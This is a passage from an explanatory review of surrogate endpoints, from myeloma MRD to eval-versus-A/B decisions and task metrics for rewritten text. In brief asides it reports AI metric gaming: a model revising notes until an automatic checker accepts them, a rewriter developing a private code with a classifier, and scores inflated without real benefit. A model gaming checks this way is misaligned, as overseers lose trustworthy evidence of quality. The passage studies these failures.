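1. Use the completed trials to estimate how the outcome depends on the surrogate, separately for treated and control patients.
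2. Estimate how much these curves vary from trial to trial.
3. Generate several hundred pairs of plausible curves for the new trial.
4. Apply each pair to the surrogate values measured in the new trial, and calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome.
5. Count the share of results below zero.

They call this share the "resilience probability", a confusing name because a low value is good. In simulations with ten completed trials of 200 patients, the average estimates were close to the truth when the method could fit flexible curves. For example, it gave 0.757 when the true probability of harm was 0.770, and 0.034 when it was 0.029. Restricting the method to straight lines could make the estimates very wrong. In one setting, the straight-line version gave 0.838 when the true probability was 0.078.

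Hsiao and Parast also tried the method on data from schizophrenia trials, in which a short symptom scale was the surrogate for a longer one. They treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial and held out two. For one psychiatrist, the new drug looked better on the short scale but worse on the long one, and the estimated probability of harm was 0.15. For the other, it looked better on both, and the estimate was 0.02. Hsiao and Parast take this as evidence that the method can tell the two cases apart. But the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the difference could easily be chance. Some of these psychiatrists treated as few as six patients with each drug, so the apparent disagreement between the scales for the first psychiatrist may also have been chance.

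### Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a type of immune cell in the bone marrow. Treatment has improved so much that older trial endpoints have become hard to use. According to FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), a draft guideline for drug companies, newly diagnosed patients now live for a median of 7 to 10 years, and more than 90% respond to some new treatments. A trial that waits for deaths therefore takes too long, and one that counts responses may need an impractically large number of patients to show that one treatment is better.

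Laboratories can now test for minimal residual disease (MRD), the few cancer cells that remain after a successful treatment. A patient is MRD-negative if a test that can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones finds none. Researchers have mostly compared MRD status with progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate for overall survival.

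The individual-level association is strong. Fierce Pharma reports a University of Miami analysis in which newly diagnosed patients who were MRD-negative after a year were about 4.7 times as likely as the others to be alive without progression, and about 4 times as likely to be alive. These figures are probably odds ratios, so reading them as ratios of probabilities would exaggerate the difference. Ge and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.37 in an analysis of 11 trials.

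The trial-level association is weaker and much less certain. *Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma*, a review, gives R² values of 0.62 to 0.97 for early analyses, which covered only newly diagnosed patients and included less sensitive tests, and 0.70 for a later analysis of 15 trials. *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma* reports 0.71 for 20 treatment comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.89. Leaving out one comparison at a time gave values from 0.63 to 0.80. Ge and colleagues obtained 0.68 and 0.69 with two methods, with intervals from 0.28 to 0.89. A third method, which weighted the trials differently, gave 0.998, but that figure is hard to trust because the method performed worst in their simulations. An R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation in treatments' effects on progression-free survival unexplained.

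The association may also depend on the patients. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with 15,304 patients in total. In newly diagnosed patients, treatments with larger effects on MRD also had larger effects on progression-free survival (p < 0.001). In patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment, the estimated relationship was about a sixth as steep and could have been due to chance (p = 0.635). OncLive (2026) describes a later analysis that did find a strong association in such patients if they had received few earlier treatments.

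No regulator has said how strong the statistical evidence must be. The i2TEAMM, an international group of myeloma researchers, set its own thresholds. As Ge and colleagues describe them, a surrogate is fully validated if all of the following hold:

- One of two estimates of the trial-level R² is above 0.8, with a lower confidence limit above 0.6.
- Neither estimate is below 0.7.
- The individual-level odds ratio is above 3, with a lower confidence limit above 1.

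Even if a surrogate misses the trial-level thresholds, its odds ratio alone can qualify it as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the standard for accelerated approval.

Ge and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials to test how well these rules work. With a true trial-level R² of 0.30 and an odds ratio of 1, which means no individual-level association, the surrogate still qualified as reasonably likely in 98.8% of simulations and as fully validated in 5.6%. A very good surrogate, with true values of 0.95 and 7, qualified as fully validated in only 74.5%.

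The high pass rate for bad surrogates comes from the odds ratio, which the standard method overestimated in every setting. When the true value was 1, the average estimate was about 5.6. One explanation Ge and colleagues suggest is that patients who live longer have more chance to be recorded as responders. In simulations designed to resemble the 11 myeloma trials, a true odds ratio of 4 produced an average estimate of 13, so the 4.37 from the real trials may be too high. The R² estimates were better, but tended to be too high when the true value was low and too low when it was high.

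In a briefing document for its advisers, the FDA (2024) made its own estimates of both associations and of surrogate threshold effects. It used the threshold effects to calculate examples of the MRD-negative rate that a new treatment would need to achieve. In April 2024, the advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept MRD as an endpoint for accelerated approval. That endorsement is limited, and even the i2TEAMM said its data did not support replacing progression-free survival in large, late-stage trials, according to OncLive's *FDA's ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval*. In *Minimal Residual Disease–Based End Point for Accelerated Assessment of Clinical Trials*, Shi, Paiva and colleagues (2025) later analyzed data from 4,773 patients in 11 trials and concluded that the endpoint could support accelerated approval, according to The ASCO Post's *MRD-Based Endpoint to Support Accelerated Approval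 of Treatment for Multiple Myeloma*.

The FDA's draft guideline of January 2026 follows the advisers' vote. It says the trial to confirm a benefit should generally be under way before approval. A company can also use a single randomised trial both to seek approval and to confirm the benefit, first reporting MRD and then following the same patients for progression and survival. The guideline says there isn't enough evidence to use MRD for maintenance treatment or for smouldering myeloma, an early form of the disease.

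On 13 August 2026, the FDA granted accelerated approval to iberdomide, in combination with two other drugs, for patients who had already had at least one treatment. In the trial, 41% of the 207 patients on the new combination had an MRD-negative complete response, compared with 21% of the 213 on a standard combination (FDA, 2026). The manufacturer calls this the first approval based on that endpoint for myeloma that has returned or resisted treatment, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Bristol Myers Squibb’s Zenbexus for Multiple Myeloma*. Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos and colleagues found the weakest evidence for this group of patients, but everyone in the trial had received only one or two earlier treatments, so the more favourable analysis probably applies to them.

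*Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, a commentary on the approval, points out that the result shows deeper clearance of the disease but doesn't show that patients live longer or better. The trial will report progression-free and overall survival later. The FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval if the benefit is not verified. Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, count 31 cancer drugs whose accelerated approvals it has withdrawn, 25 of them since 2020.

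### Surrogates built from many measures

No single measurement may capture everything a treatment does, so researchers have tried combining several. The best-known method is the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang published in its current form in 2025. It is a prediction of the true endpoint from the surrogates S and the patient's characteristics before treatment, X:

h(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s].

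1. Take existing data in which someone measured X, S and Y, and train a model to predict Y from X and S.
2. Run a new trial that measures only X and S.
3. Calculate the model's prediction for every patient in the trial.
4. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

The result is an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect on Y if two assumptions hold. The first is that Prentice's fourth criterion holds among patients with the same X. The second, comparability, is that X and S predict Y in the same way in the new trial as in the old data. Adding measurements makes only the first assumption more plausible, since a side effect that one blood test misses may show up in another.

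Stijven and Gilbert expect these assumptions to fail in most applications. They therefore treat the index as just another candidate surrogate and measure its trial-level association. They tried this on six trials of Covid-19 vaccines in people who had never had the disease, counting two parts of one trial as separate trials. The candidate surrogates were measurements of antibodies in the blood, and the true endpoint was infection with symptoms.

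| Antibody measurement | Trial-level correlation, measurement alone | Trial-level correlation, surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies that bind to the virus's spike protein | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Ability to neutralise the original strain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Ability to neutralise the strains then in circulation | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The best correlation, 0.88, corresponds to an R² of 0.77. Choosing a better measurement, one adjusted for the strains people were actually encountering, raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.77. Using the index raised it less, from 0.77 to 0.88. With six trials, neither gain is certain. The 95% confidence interval for the best index's correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.95, and in simulations with only six trials, such intervals missed the true value too often.

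Stijven and Gilbert also checked what would make the estimate more precise. The interval shrank only to 0.43–0.93 when they assumed that each trial had measured its effects with a quarter of the variance, but to 0.78–0.93 when they assumed that they had four copies of each trial. Enrolling more patients in the same few trials would therefore improve precision much less than running more trials.

Margueritte and colleagues object to using the index as a trial's official endpoint because it depends partly on characteristics patients had before treatment, which the treatment can't change. Regulators generally do not accept this in an endpoint, partly because a company could influence the estimated effect through its choice of patients. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for a formula that can be set in advance and uses only measurements taken after treatment starts.

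They tested both approaches on a trial of an early childhood programme for premature babies with low birth weight. The true endpoint was IQ at age three, and the surrogates were developmental measurements up to age two. In the held-out test data, the programme raised IQ by 6.47 points. Two versions of the surrogate index estimated 4.79 and 6.27, and one of the new formulas estimated 5.49. Across repeated samples, that formula had the smallest average error, at 1.35 points against 2.32 and 1.70 for the two indices. Every method would have shown that the programme worked a year before the children's IQ was measured.

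This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. Margueritte and colleagues randomly divided the families in one trial, using 70% to build the formulas and 30% to test them. Comparability was almost guaranteed because both groups covered the same population and programme. A different programme might teach children to do well on the tests given at age two without raising their IQ a year later.

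### A new kind of treatment

The five invented trials in scenario 1 had an R² of 0.96. For a drug that raises the share of patients with good blood values by 40 points, they predict a survival gain of 5.8 to 13.8 points. The drug with the worse side effect raises that share by 40 points but lowers survival by 10 points. The five trials could not have revealed this, because none of their drugs had that side effect.

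The prediction interval assumes that the new trial comes from the same population of trials as the old ones. Stijven and Gilbert make this assumption explicit and define their population as every large Covid-19 vaccine trial that someone could have run in 2020–2021. They admit that this definition is vague, but say that it determines where the conclusions apply. Even if antibodies were an excellent surrogate in those trials, that would not justify using them for vaccines that work by a different mechanism, or against different variants of the virus. Hsiao and Parast's method allows the relationship between surrogate and outcome to vary between trials, but it estimates the amount of variation from the completed trials. It too will underestimate the risk that the surrogate misleads if the new treatment differs from the old ones in a way that the old ones did not differ from one another.

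This is already a practical problem in myeloma. CAR T-cell therapies, which modify a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer, are among the most important new treatments for the disease. The FDA says in a footnote to its draft guideline that the analyses its advisers discussed included no trials of these therapies, and that nobody knows whether the results apply to them. *Measurable Residual Disease Testing in Multiple Myeloma Following T-Cell Redirecting Therapies* makes the same point about the wider group of treatments that direct immune cells against the cancer.

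It can also be hard to say which treatments are of the same kind. Nine of the 11 trials that Ge and colleagues analysed tested daratumumab or isatuximab, two antibodies that attach to the same protein on myeloma cells. An R² from those trials is mainly evidence about adding such an antibody to other drugs. Iberdomide works differently, but patients in its trial took it with daratumumab, so one could argue either way whether the old results apply. This can't be settled from the statistics, so someone has to judge it from what is known about how the drugs work, and CAST showed how badly such judgments can go wrong.

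The only direct evidence that a surrogate can be trusted for a new kind of treatment comes from trials of that kind that measure the true endpoint. So the surrogate can't replace the long trial for the first few such treatments, though it may still let patients have the drug while the trial continues.

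## Whether the surrogate criteria apply to transformed data

A hospital that checks only whether rewritten notes keep their labels is much like a regulator who sees only blood tests. The medical terms translate as follows.

| Medicine | Transformed data |
|---|---|
| Patient | Record |
| Treatment | Transformation |
| Surrogate endpoint | Task metric, such as label agreement |
| True endpoint | Fidelity |
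| Trial of one treatment | Test of one transformation on many records |
| Class of drugs | Transformation class, a set of transformations similar enough that experience with some is a guide to the next |

If this translation is sound, the case against trusting a task score runs as follows.

1. A transformation affects a record's label and its content much as a treatment affects a patient's surrogate and true endpoints.
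2. People use task metrics in place of fidelity.
3. One measure can stand in for another only if transformations' effects on the first predict their effects on the second.
4. Nobody has shown that effects on task metrics predict effects on fidelity.

It follows that a good task score alone is not a reason to trust what the records say.

### How far the comparison holds

Records are easier to study than patients in one respect, because the same record can go through every transformation and each result can be compared with the source. A patient in a trial gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees how that patient would have done on the other. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), widely used measures of surrogacy may depend on assumptions about that unseen outcome, which no trial can verify.

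Unlike a drug, which can improve survival, a transformation can't improve fidelity, because the source already matches itself perfectly. The useful comparison is therefore usually between two transformations. In that comparison, the surrogate paradox occurs when switching from one rewriter to another raises the task score but lowers fidelity.

The causal argument is also weaker than in medicine. Lowering blood pressure helps prevent strokes, but preserving a review's positive label does not help preserve the origin of the glasses. The rewriting process determines both, and they are preserved together only if a model that rewrites one part of a text accurately also rewrites the rest accurately. That may be true of some models, but it needs evidence.

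The argument applies when someone will rely on what the text says, as a pharmacist relies on a clinical note. If the data has only one use, such as training a single sentiment classifier, task metrics are not being used in place of fidelity.

### Equal labels, unequal fidelity

Label agreement would be a very powerful surrogate if it met Prentice's fourth criterion. Let Z be the transformation, S whether a record keeps its label, and Y the record's fidelity. The criterion requires P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), so records that kept their label must have the same average fidelity under every transformation, and the same must hold among records that lost it.

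If a transformation has label agreement A, its average fidelity is

A × (average for records that kept their label) + (1 − A) × (average for records that lost it).

Under Prentice's criterion, the two averages in brackets are the same for every transformation, so two transformations with equal label agreement must be equally faithful.

The criterion could hold only if transformations that preserve the label equally well also preserve everything else equally well. Most of the text has no effect on the label, so there is no general reason to expect this. The criterion fails when comparing a careful paraphraser with a writer who sees only the label, since both can reach 100% label agreement. In the six-claim example, two models with the same label agreement could get 91% and 58% of the claims right.

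*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) includes a small study that shows the problem in real rewrites. Seven annotators from the researchers' organisation judged six anonymisers' rewrites of a sample of 100 biographies and chatbot prompts. At least three annotators judged each rewrite, without knowing which anonymiser had produced it. The table gives the share of favourable judgments.

| Anonymiser | Task still possible | Main meaning kept | No invented facts |
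|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| OpenPII | 87% | 78% | 84% |
| RUPTA | 87% | 57% | 70% |
| Adversarial Feedback | 86% | 82% | 42% |
| Optimised prompt | 85% | 63% | 81% |
| DP-Prompt | 8% | 27% | 78% |

OpenPII, which finds and masks personal details, scored only one point higher on the task than Adversarial Feedback, in which one model repeatedly tries to identify the person and another revises the text. But OpenPII's score for avoiding invented facts was twice as high. DP-Prompt made the texts almost useless for the task but did much better than Adversarial Feedback at avoiding invented facts. Across the six methods, usefulness has a rank correlation of 0.14 with the absence of invented facts and 0.67 with preservation of the main meaning. These correlations, and those in the next comparison, are this reference's own calculations from published scores. They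 are rough because there are only six methods and the researchers tested RUPTA only on biographies.

As in drug trials, a surrogate that fails Prentice's criterion can still be useful. Task scores could be a good guide to faithfulness if transformations that do better on the task also tend to be more faithful.

### Nine rewriting mechanisms

The PrivFill paper offers a rough way to test this. Meisenbacher and colleagues scored nine rewriting mechanisms on the same datasets, using both a classifier's F1 and the embedding similarity between rewrites and originals. Each mechanism can be treated as one trial, with F1 as the surrogate and similarity as a proxy for fidelity. A mechanism's effect is its score minus the originals' score, but subtracting the same number from every score does not change the ranking.

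| Mechanism | BBC News: similarity | BBC News: F1 | DocNLI: similarity | DocNLI: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-BART, more noise | 0.17 | 46.67 | 0.18 | 75.10 |
| DP-BART, less noise | 0.45 | 89.42 | 0.47 | 76.48 |
| DP-Prompt, more noise | 0.20 | 29.31 | 0.20 | 54.34 |
| DP-Prompt, less noise | 0.59 | 88.15 | 0.48 | 60.14 |
| PrivFill, more noise | 0.35 | 89.95 | 0.25 | 69.47 |
| PrivFill, less noise | 0.65 | 96.61 | 0.52 | 71.66 |
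| PrivFill without noise (BART-large) | 0.82 | 97.04 | 0.75 | 73.71 |
| PrivFill without noise (FLAN-T5-base) | 0.80 | 97.99 | 0.69 | 74.51 |
| PrivFill without noise (FLAN-T5-large) | 0.80 | 98.20 | 0.70 | 73.41 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of mechanisms and d is the difference between a mechanism's two ranks. On BBC News, Σd² is 16.5, so the correlation is 1 − 99/720 = 0.86. On DocNLI, Σd² is 106 and the correlation is 0.12. On a third dataset, research abstracts sorted by field, the correlation is 0.96.

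The correlation is lowest on DocNLI, which is odd because its labels depend on what a document claims, while BBC and abstract labels depend on the topic. One explanation is that embedding similarity also reflects topic more than individual claims. Two measures of topic would correlate even if neither detected errors in the football scores. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that F1 tracks fidelity.

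The low correlation is also fragile, because it depends entirely on DP-BART, whose noisier version has the second-highest F1 on DocNLI but the lowest similarity. Without the two DP-BART versions, the correlation on DocNLI rises to 0.86, while on BBC News it is still 0.85. DP-BART may belong to a different transformation class, since unlike the other two methods it does not add its noise to the choice of words. F1 could then be a reasonable guide within the other class, but such a boundary is easy to find after seeing the scores. A convincing test would define the classes first and then try new mechanisms.

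Nine mechanisms is a small sample, and they are not independent because they are variants of three methods. Even if they were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.97 for BBC News and from −0.6 to 0.75 for DocNLI. Some of the ranks are also little more than chance, because five DocNLI scores lie between 73.4 and 76.5, and the standard deviation over three training runs was as high as 2.5 for two of them. Similarity is only a proxy for fidelity, so a better study would check each claim instead. As far as the published evidence goes, nobody has yet shown that task metrics predict fidelity.

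### When a company can skip the real test

Companies that build products on language models have a similar problem, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical criteria to it directly. For example, a company that wants to change the instructions of a customer support program can run an "eval", in which a judge scores the program's answers to a fixed set of tasks. It can also run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and measures outcomes such as whether their problems stay solved for seven days. The eval is quicker, but the A/B test measures the effects on users, which are what the company cares about.

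Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, distinguishes four levels at which an eval can be valid. The table's last column adds a counterpart for transformed data.

| Level | What has to hold | Counterpart for transformed data |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge agrees with people about individual answers | The classifier labels individual outputs correctly |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models as people do | Task scores rank very different rewriters by fidelity |
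| Unit | A change affects a user's outcome only through that user's score | Outputs with the same label result are equally faithful, whichever rewriter produced them |
| Trial | A change's effect on the eval predicts its effect on users | A change to the rewriter affects the task score and fidelity in a predictable way |

Developers usually test the first two levels, but a company that wants to skip the A/B test needs the last. A judge can be excellent at assessing individual answers and still fail at that level.

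Schultzberg proves with a short example that unit-level validity does not guarantee it either. Each of four equally likely changes raises the eval score by one or two points, and within each change a user's outcome depends on the user's score and random noise.

| Change | Effect on the score | Effect of each extra point on the outcome | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | +1 |
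| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Prentice's criteria hold within every change, because once we know a user's score, we learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which version the user had. Yet a rise of one or two points is as likely to come with harm as with benefit, so the eval is useless for deciding what to release.

An eval can also be a perfect guide for the company and still fail Prentice's fourth criterion. Suppose each change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but unrelated noise affects each user's score and outcome. The effect on the eval then equals the effect on users. But an individual's score is only a noisy sign of what the change did, so knowing which version the user had still helps to predict the outcome, which violates the criterion.

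### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns trial-level validity into a rule for new changes.

1. Collect past changes that went through both an eval and an A/B test.
2. Estimate how the two effects vary together, after subtracting the variation due to sampling noise.
3. For a new change, use its eval result to calculate the probability that its real effect on users is zero or negative.
4. Release ("ship") the change if that probability is at most a chosen limit α. Drop ("kill") it if the probability of a positive effect is at most α. Otherwise, run an A/B test.

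If the effects follow a normal distribution and x is the measured change in the eval score, the expected effect on users is

m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY / A)(x − μ_S),

with variance v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY² / A. Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the eval and on users, Ω_SY is the covariance of the true effects, Ω_YY is the variance of the true effects on users, and A is the variance of measured eval effects, including noise. The probability of no benefit is Φ(−m(x) / √v), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The rule ships any change whose x is above the point where this equals α, which is a surrogate threshold effect like the one used for drugs.

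In the paper's main example, the trial-level R² is 0.6 and α is 10%. The company ships changes that raise the eval score by at least 2.94 percentage points and kills those that lower it by at least 3.02. It ships 14% of changes and kills 6% under this rule, and the other 80% still need an A/B test. Ignoring the noise in past results would lower the estimated R² to 0.24. The nine-mechanism comparison doesn't correct for this kind of noise, which may have weakened its correlations.

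The rule also needs past changes of the same kind as the new one. Suppose one class of changes lowers both the eval score and the outcome on average, another raises both, and the two effects are unrelated within each class. Pooling the classes creates a correlation from the gap between their averages. In Schultzberg's example, the R² is zero in each class and 0.81 in the pooled data. In a simulation, when a pooled rule was applied to the class with the weaker relationship, 10.6% of shipped changes failed to help users, though the rule was supposed to limit this to 5%.

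The BBC correlation may partly result from pooling mechanisms that differ greatly in both similarity and F1, from DP-Prompt's gibberish to PrivFill's fluent prose. Among the three versions of PrivFill without noise, the one with the highest similarity has the lowest F1, though the difference amounts to fewer than four test articles.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

A judge that makes the same kinds of mistake on both versions is not a serious problem. If it accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones in each version, it shrinks every measured effect by 15% but does not change the sign. The rule can allow for this.

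The result can be badly wrong if the judge is less accurate on one version. Suppose a change raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but the judge accepts only 87% of good answers in the new style, compared with 90% in the old one. It wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers in both versions.

- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% accepted
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% accepted

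A 2-point improvement looks like a 0.25-point loss. Adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. To correct it, the company needs people to label answers from both versions.

Transformed data seems especially prone to errors that differ between the texts being compared, because rewriting usually changes a text's style. A classifier may be more accurate on sources than on outputs, and a judge may favour texts written by its own model. For example, in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judge models checked the answers of two dental coaching programs for invented claims. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged one program 17.5 percentage points more often than the other, while the other four judges found gaps of only 1 to 3.5 points, which could have been chance. Without experts' verdicts, nobody can tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol was catching real errors or being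 unfairly strict with one program.

### What happens once people trust the score

Once the company uses the rule, it ships some changes without an A/B test and doesn't learn how users respond to them, so it loses some of the evidence for the rule. If developers find ways to raise the eval score without helping users, the remaining A/B tests may look almost the same as before.

Schultzberg simulated this. After the relationship broke down for changes with large true eval effects, 31% of shipped changes failed to help users, instead of the promised 10%. When the company only monitored the remaining A/B tests, it detected the break in 1.7% of runs. When it also tested a random 40% of the changes it shipped, it detected the break in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 rounds of releases.

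An organisation that stops reading its rewrites because label agreement is high takes the same risk. But if it keeps the sources, it can check old outputs later, whereas the company can't recover the results of an A/B test it never ran.

Schultzberg also tried the rule on real experiments by the website Upworthy, which showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the trial-level R² was only 0.023, although both measures were fairly precise. The rule required a rating increase of at least 134 points to ship a headline, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change was sent to an A/B test.

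This was a deliberately poor match, since clear headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks, so the result is weak evidence about evals designed to predict clicks. It does show that the rule can screen out an uninformative score, but the rule can't detect every problem. When Schultzberg simulated an eval that predicted poorly for a hidden fifth of the changes, 26% of shipped changes failed to help users, even though the overall R² estimate was about right.

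### Why not check fidelity directly?

Medicine may be the wrong model for transformed data. It uses surrogates to avoid waiting years to observe deaths, but anyone who has both the source and the output can compare them now, so a surrogate may be unnecessary.

This is a good objection, and falling costs make it stronger. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes to write a list of criteria for judging the notes of one consultation, which cost about $29.50. A model wrote such lists for about $0.02 each. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a system that writes clinical notes and checks them automatically took a median of about 60 to 85 seconds per round.

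But people who use the data, such as the recipients of privacy rewrites or referrals, often can't see the sources. They have to rely on whoever holds the sources, and that holder may have published only a task score. Checking every record by hand is also too expensive for large datasets. At $29.50 per consultation, the criteria alone would cost $29.5 million for a million consultations.

The objection does undermine one excuse for using task metrics. Researchers can test whether a task metric predicts fidelity without waiting. They could run the same 200 records through ten rewriters, check the claims in all 2,000 outputs, and see whether the rewriters with higher task scores were more faithful. This would take far less work than the trials used to validate a surrogate for cancer drugs.

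### Are fidelity scores surrogates too?

Automatic measures of fidelity can also fail. *TAU-EVAL* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2025) compared five common text metrics with how well classifiers worked on anonymised text from eight datasets. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures rank every pair of anonymisers in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The averages ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. Embedding similarity scored 0.88 on medical inference, but BERTScore, another similarity metric, scored only 0.007 on hate speech. No metric reliably tracked lost usefulness across the tasks.

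Even the 0.88 may partly reflect pooling. The calculation seems to combine programs that remove personal details with programs that disguise an author's style, and on the medical task every program of the first kind did better than every program of the second.

These results show that similarity scores and task scores are poor substitutes for each other, but they don't show which is closer to the truth. Similarity scores don't check claims, and metrics built to check facts have their own problems. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six such metrics, and all did worse on summaries where superficial clues, such as shared words, were misleading. For several, adding harmless but empty sentences to a summary often raised its score more than using a more accurate summarising model did.

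The most robust of the six was a judge based on GPT-4o mini, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, but in 3.1% when the researchers altered the source to contradict well-known facts. This matters for transformed data because a true claim can still be a fabrication if the source doesn't support it.

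Newer judges also make mistakes. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked events that another system had extracted from mental health records. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.986 for correct events but only 0.669 for errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges are poor at detecting hallucinations in clinical summaries and sometimes agree with experts less than BERTScore does.

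A model can also revise its work until it passes an automatic checker. The checker in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* accepted 98.4% of notes by GPT-4.1, which had up to three rounds to pass, but only 32.4% of the reference notes for the same consultations. It rated the two sets almost equally accurate, at 0.992 and 0.989, but rated the reference notes less complete, so acceptance by the checker is not a simple measure of accuracy.

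Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study in which unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the company's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra errors may be false alarms, but others are probably real errors that the clinicians missed. People may also care about different things than a score's designers do. In the survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues, participants chose the rewrite with the highest combined score for meaning, fluency and readability only 48.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They had also been asked to consider privacy, which the score didn't include.

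Fidelity scores are therefore surrogates too, but a claim check at least tests the claims that matter, and experts can measure how often it errs. Suppose a judge catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If it flags 6% of the claims in a dataset, the actual share of false claims is about (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 5.9%. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on the new data, which takes some expert checking to confirm. No similar correction can estimate how many doses are wrong from agreement on a follow-up label.

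### Errors that nobody reads

A wrong dose in a record does no harm if nobody reads it. One might therefore argue that corruption matters only in the parts of a record that people use, and that task metrics already test those parts.

The first half of this argument is right about harm, and the definition of semantic corruption already allows for it by depending on the record's purpose. The second half assumes that the people who chose the task know what every later user will need. Loiseau and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced personal details in texts, a sentiment classifier's accuracy on film reviews barely changed, falling from 95.2% to 94.8%. On hate speech, a classifier's F1 fell from 83.0 to 41.6, below the 50 expected from guessing. A company that tested only sentiment would have approved a rewriter that removed content a moderator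 needs to see. Loiseau and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training made it reluctant to repeat hateful content.

The chance that somebody uses a wrong claim also grows with the number of readers. Suppose two of a note's six claims are wrong, and five colleagues each look up one claim at random. The chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer is 1 − (4/6)⁵, or 87%. Real readers don't choose at random, and they may be especially likely to look up an unusual dose or symptom, which is the kind of detail a model can't guess from context.

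Some readers process the whole record, such as a model that summarises a patient's file and may repeat an error that no person had read. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies how overlong notes and overstated diagnoses written by one model affect later models. Its instructions for checking claims treat certainty as part of the meaning, so changing a possible diagnosis to a definite one counts as a contradiction. If a later model copies the definite diagnosis into a summary, the doctor who reads it may never learn that the diagnosis was originally recorded as possible.

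The objection is strongest when the data holder knows which parts people will use and can keep them from relying on the rest.

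## When a task metric is enough

A data holder who controls how people use the outputs can sometimes rely on a task metric alone. The holder can justify this if nobody relies on content that the task doesn't test, or if earlier tests have shown that the metric predicts fidelity for the same class of transformations. In both cases, the score must not come from training on the metric, and someone has to keep auditing the outputs.

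If the tested task is the only use of the data, the metric measures what the user needs, and errors elsewhere in the records do no harm. But even a single use can be hard to define. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 196 synthetic datasets for training a model that predicts maps of radio signal strength. Of these, 123 improved the model when judged by the average squared error of its predictions, but only 93 did when judged by how well it outlined the area with a strong signal. An engineer who cares about coverage but tests the squared error would accept at least 30 datasets that don't improve the outline.

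The data holder also has to make sure that nobody reads or quotes the outputs, because a reader may believe an invented detail that doesn't affect a classifier. Suppose a company uses a model to rewrite customer complaints only to count how many concern each product. The counts are right, but a manager giving a presentation quotes a complaint in which the model has changed a noisy heater to a smoking one. The company could prevent this by deleting the rewritten complaints once it has counted them.

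Training a rewriter on the task metric can produce a private code between the rewriter and the classifier, like the one found in L2X's choice of pixels. Picking the best of many rewriters by score carries a milder form of the same risk, so the chosen rewriter needs to be tested with a classifier that wasn't used to choose it.

If people will rely on the data for more than the tested task, a task metric is enough only if it has tracked fidelity across earlier transformations of the same class. Even among closely related rewriters, a higher score can go with less complete output. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares small language models that rewrote web pages in several formats, including maths problems with solutions. In a sample of the maths outputs, all of Qwen 3's had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet models trained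 on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher, averaging 16.6 against 14.5 across four formats. The researchers blame repetition in Qwen 3's outputs, since 7,619 of 10,000 began with the word "Problem". A missing solution is not a false claim, but anyone who used the training score to find the rewriter with more complete outputs would have chosen the wrong one.

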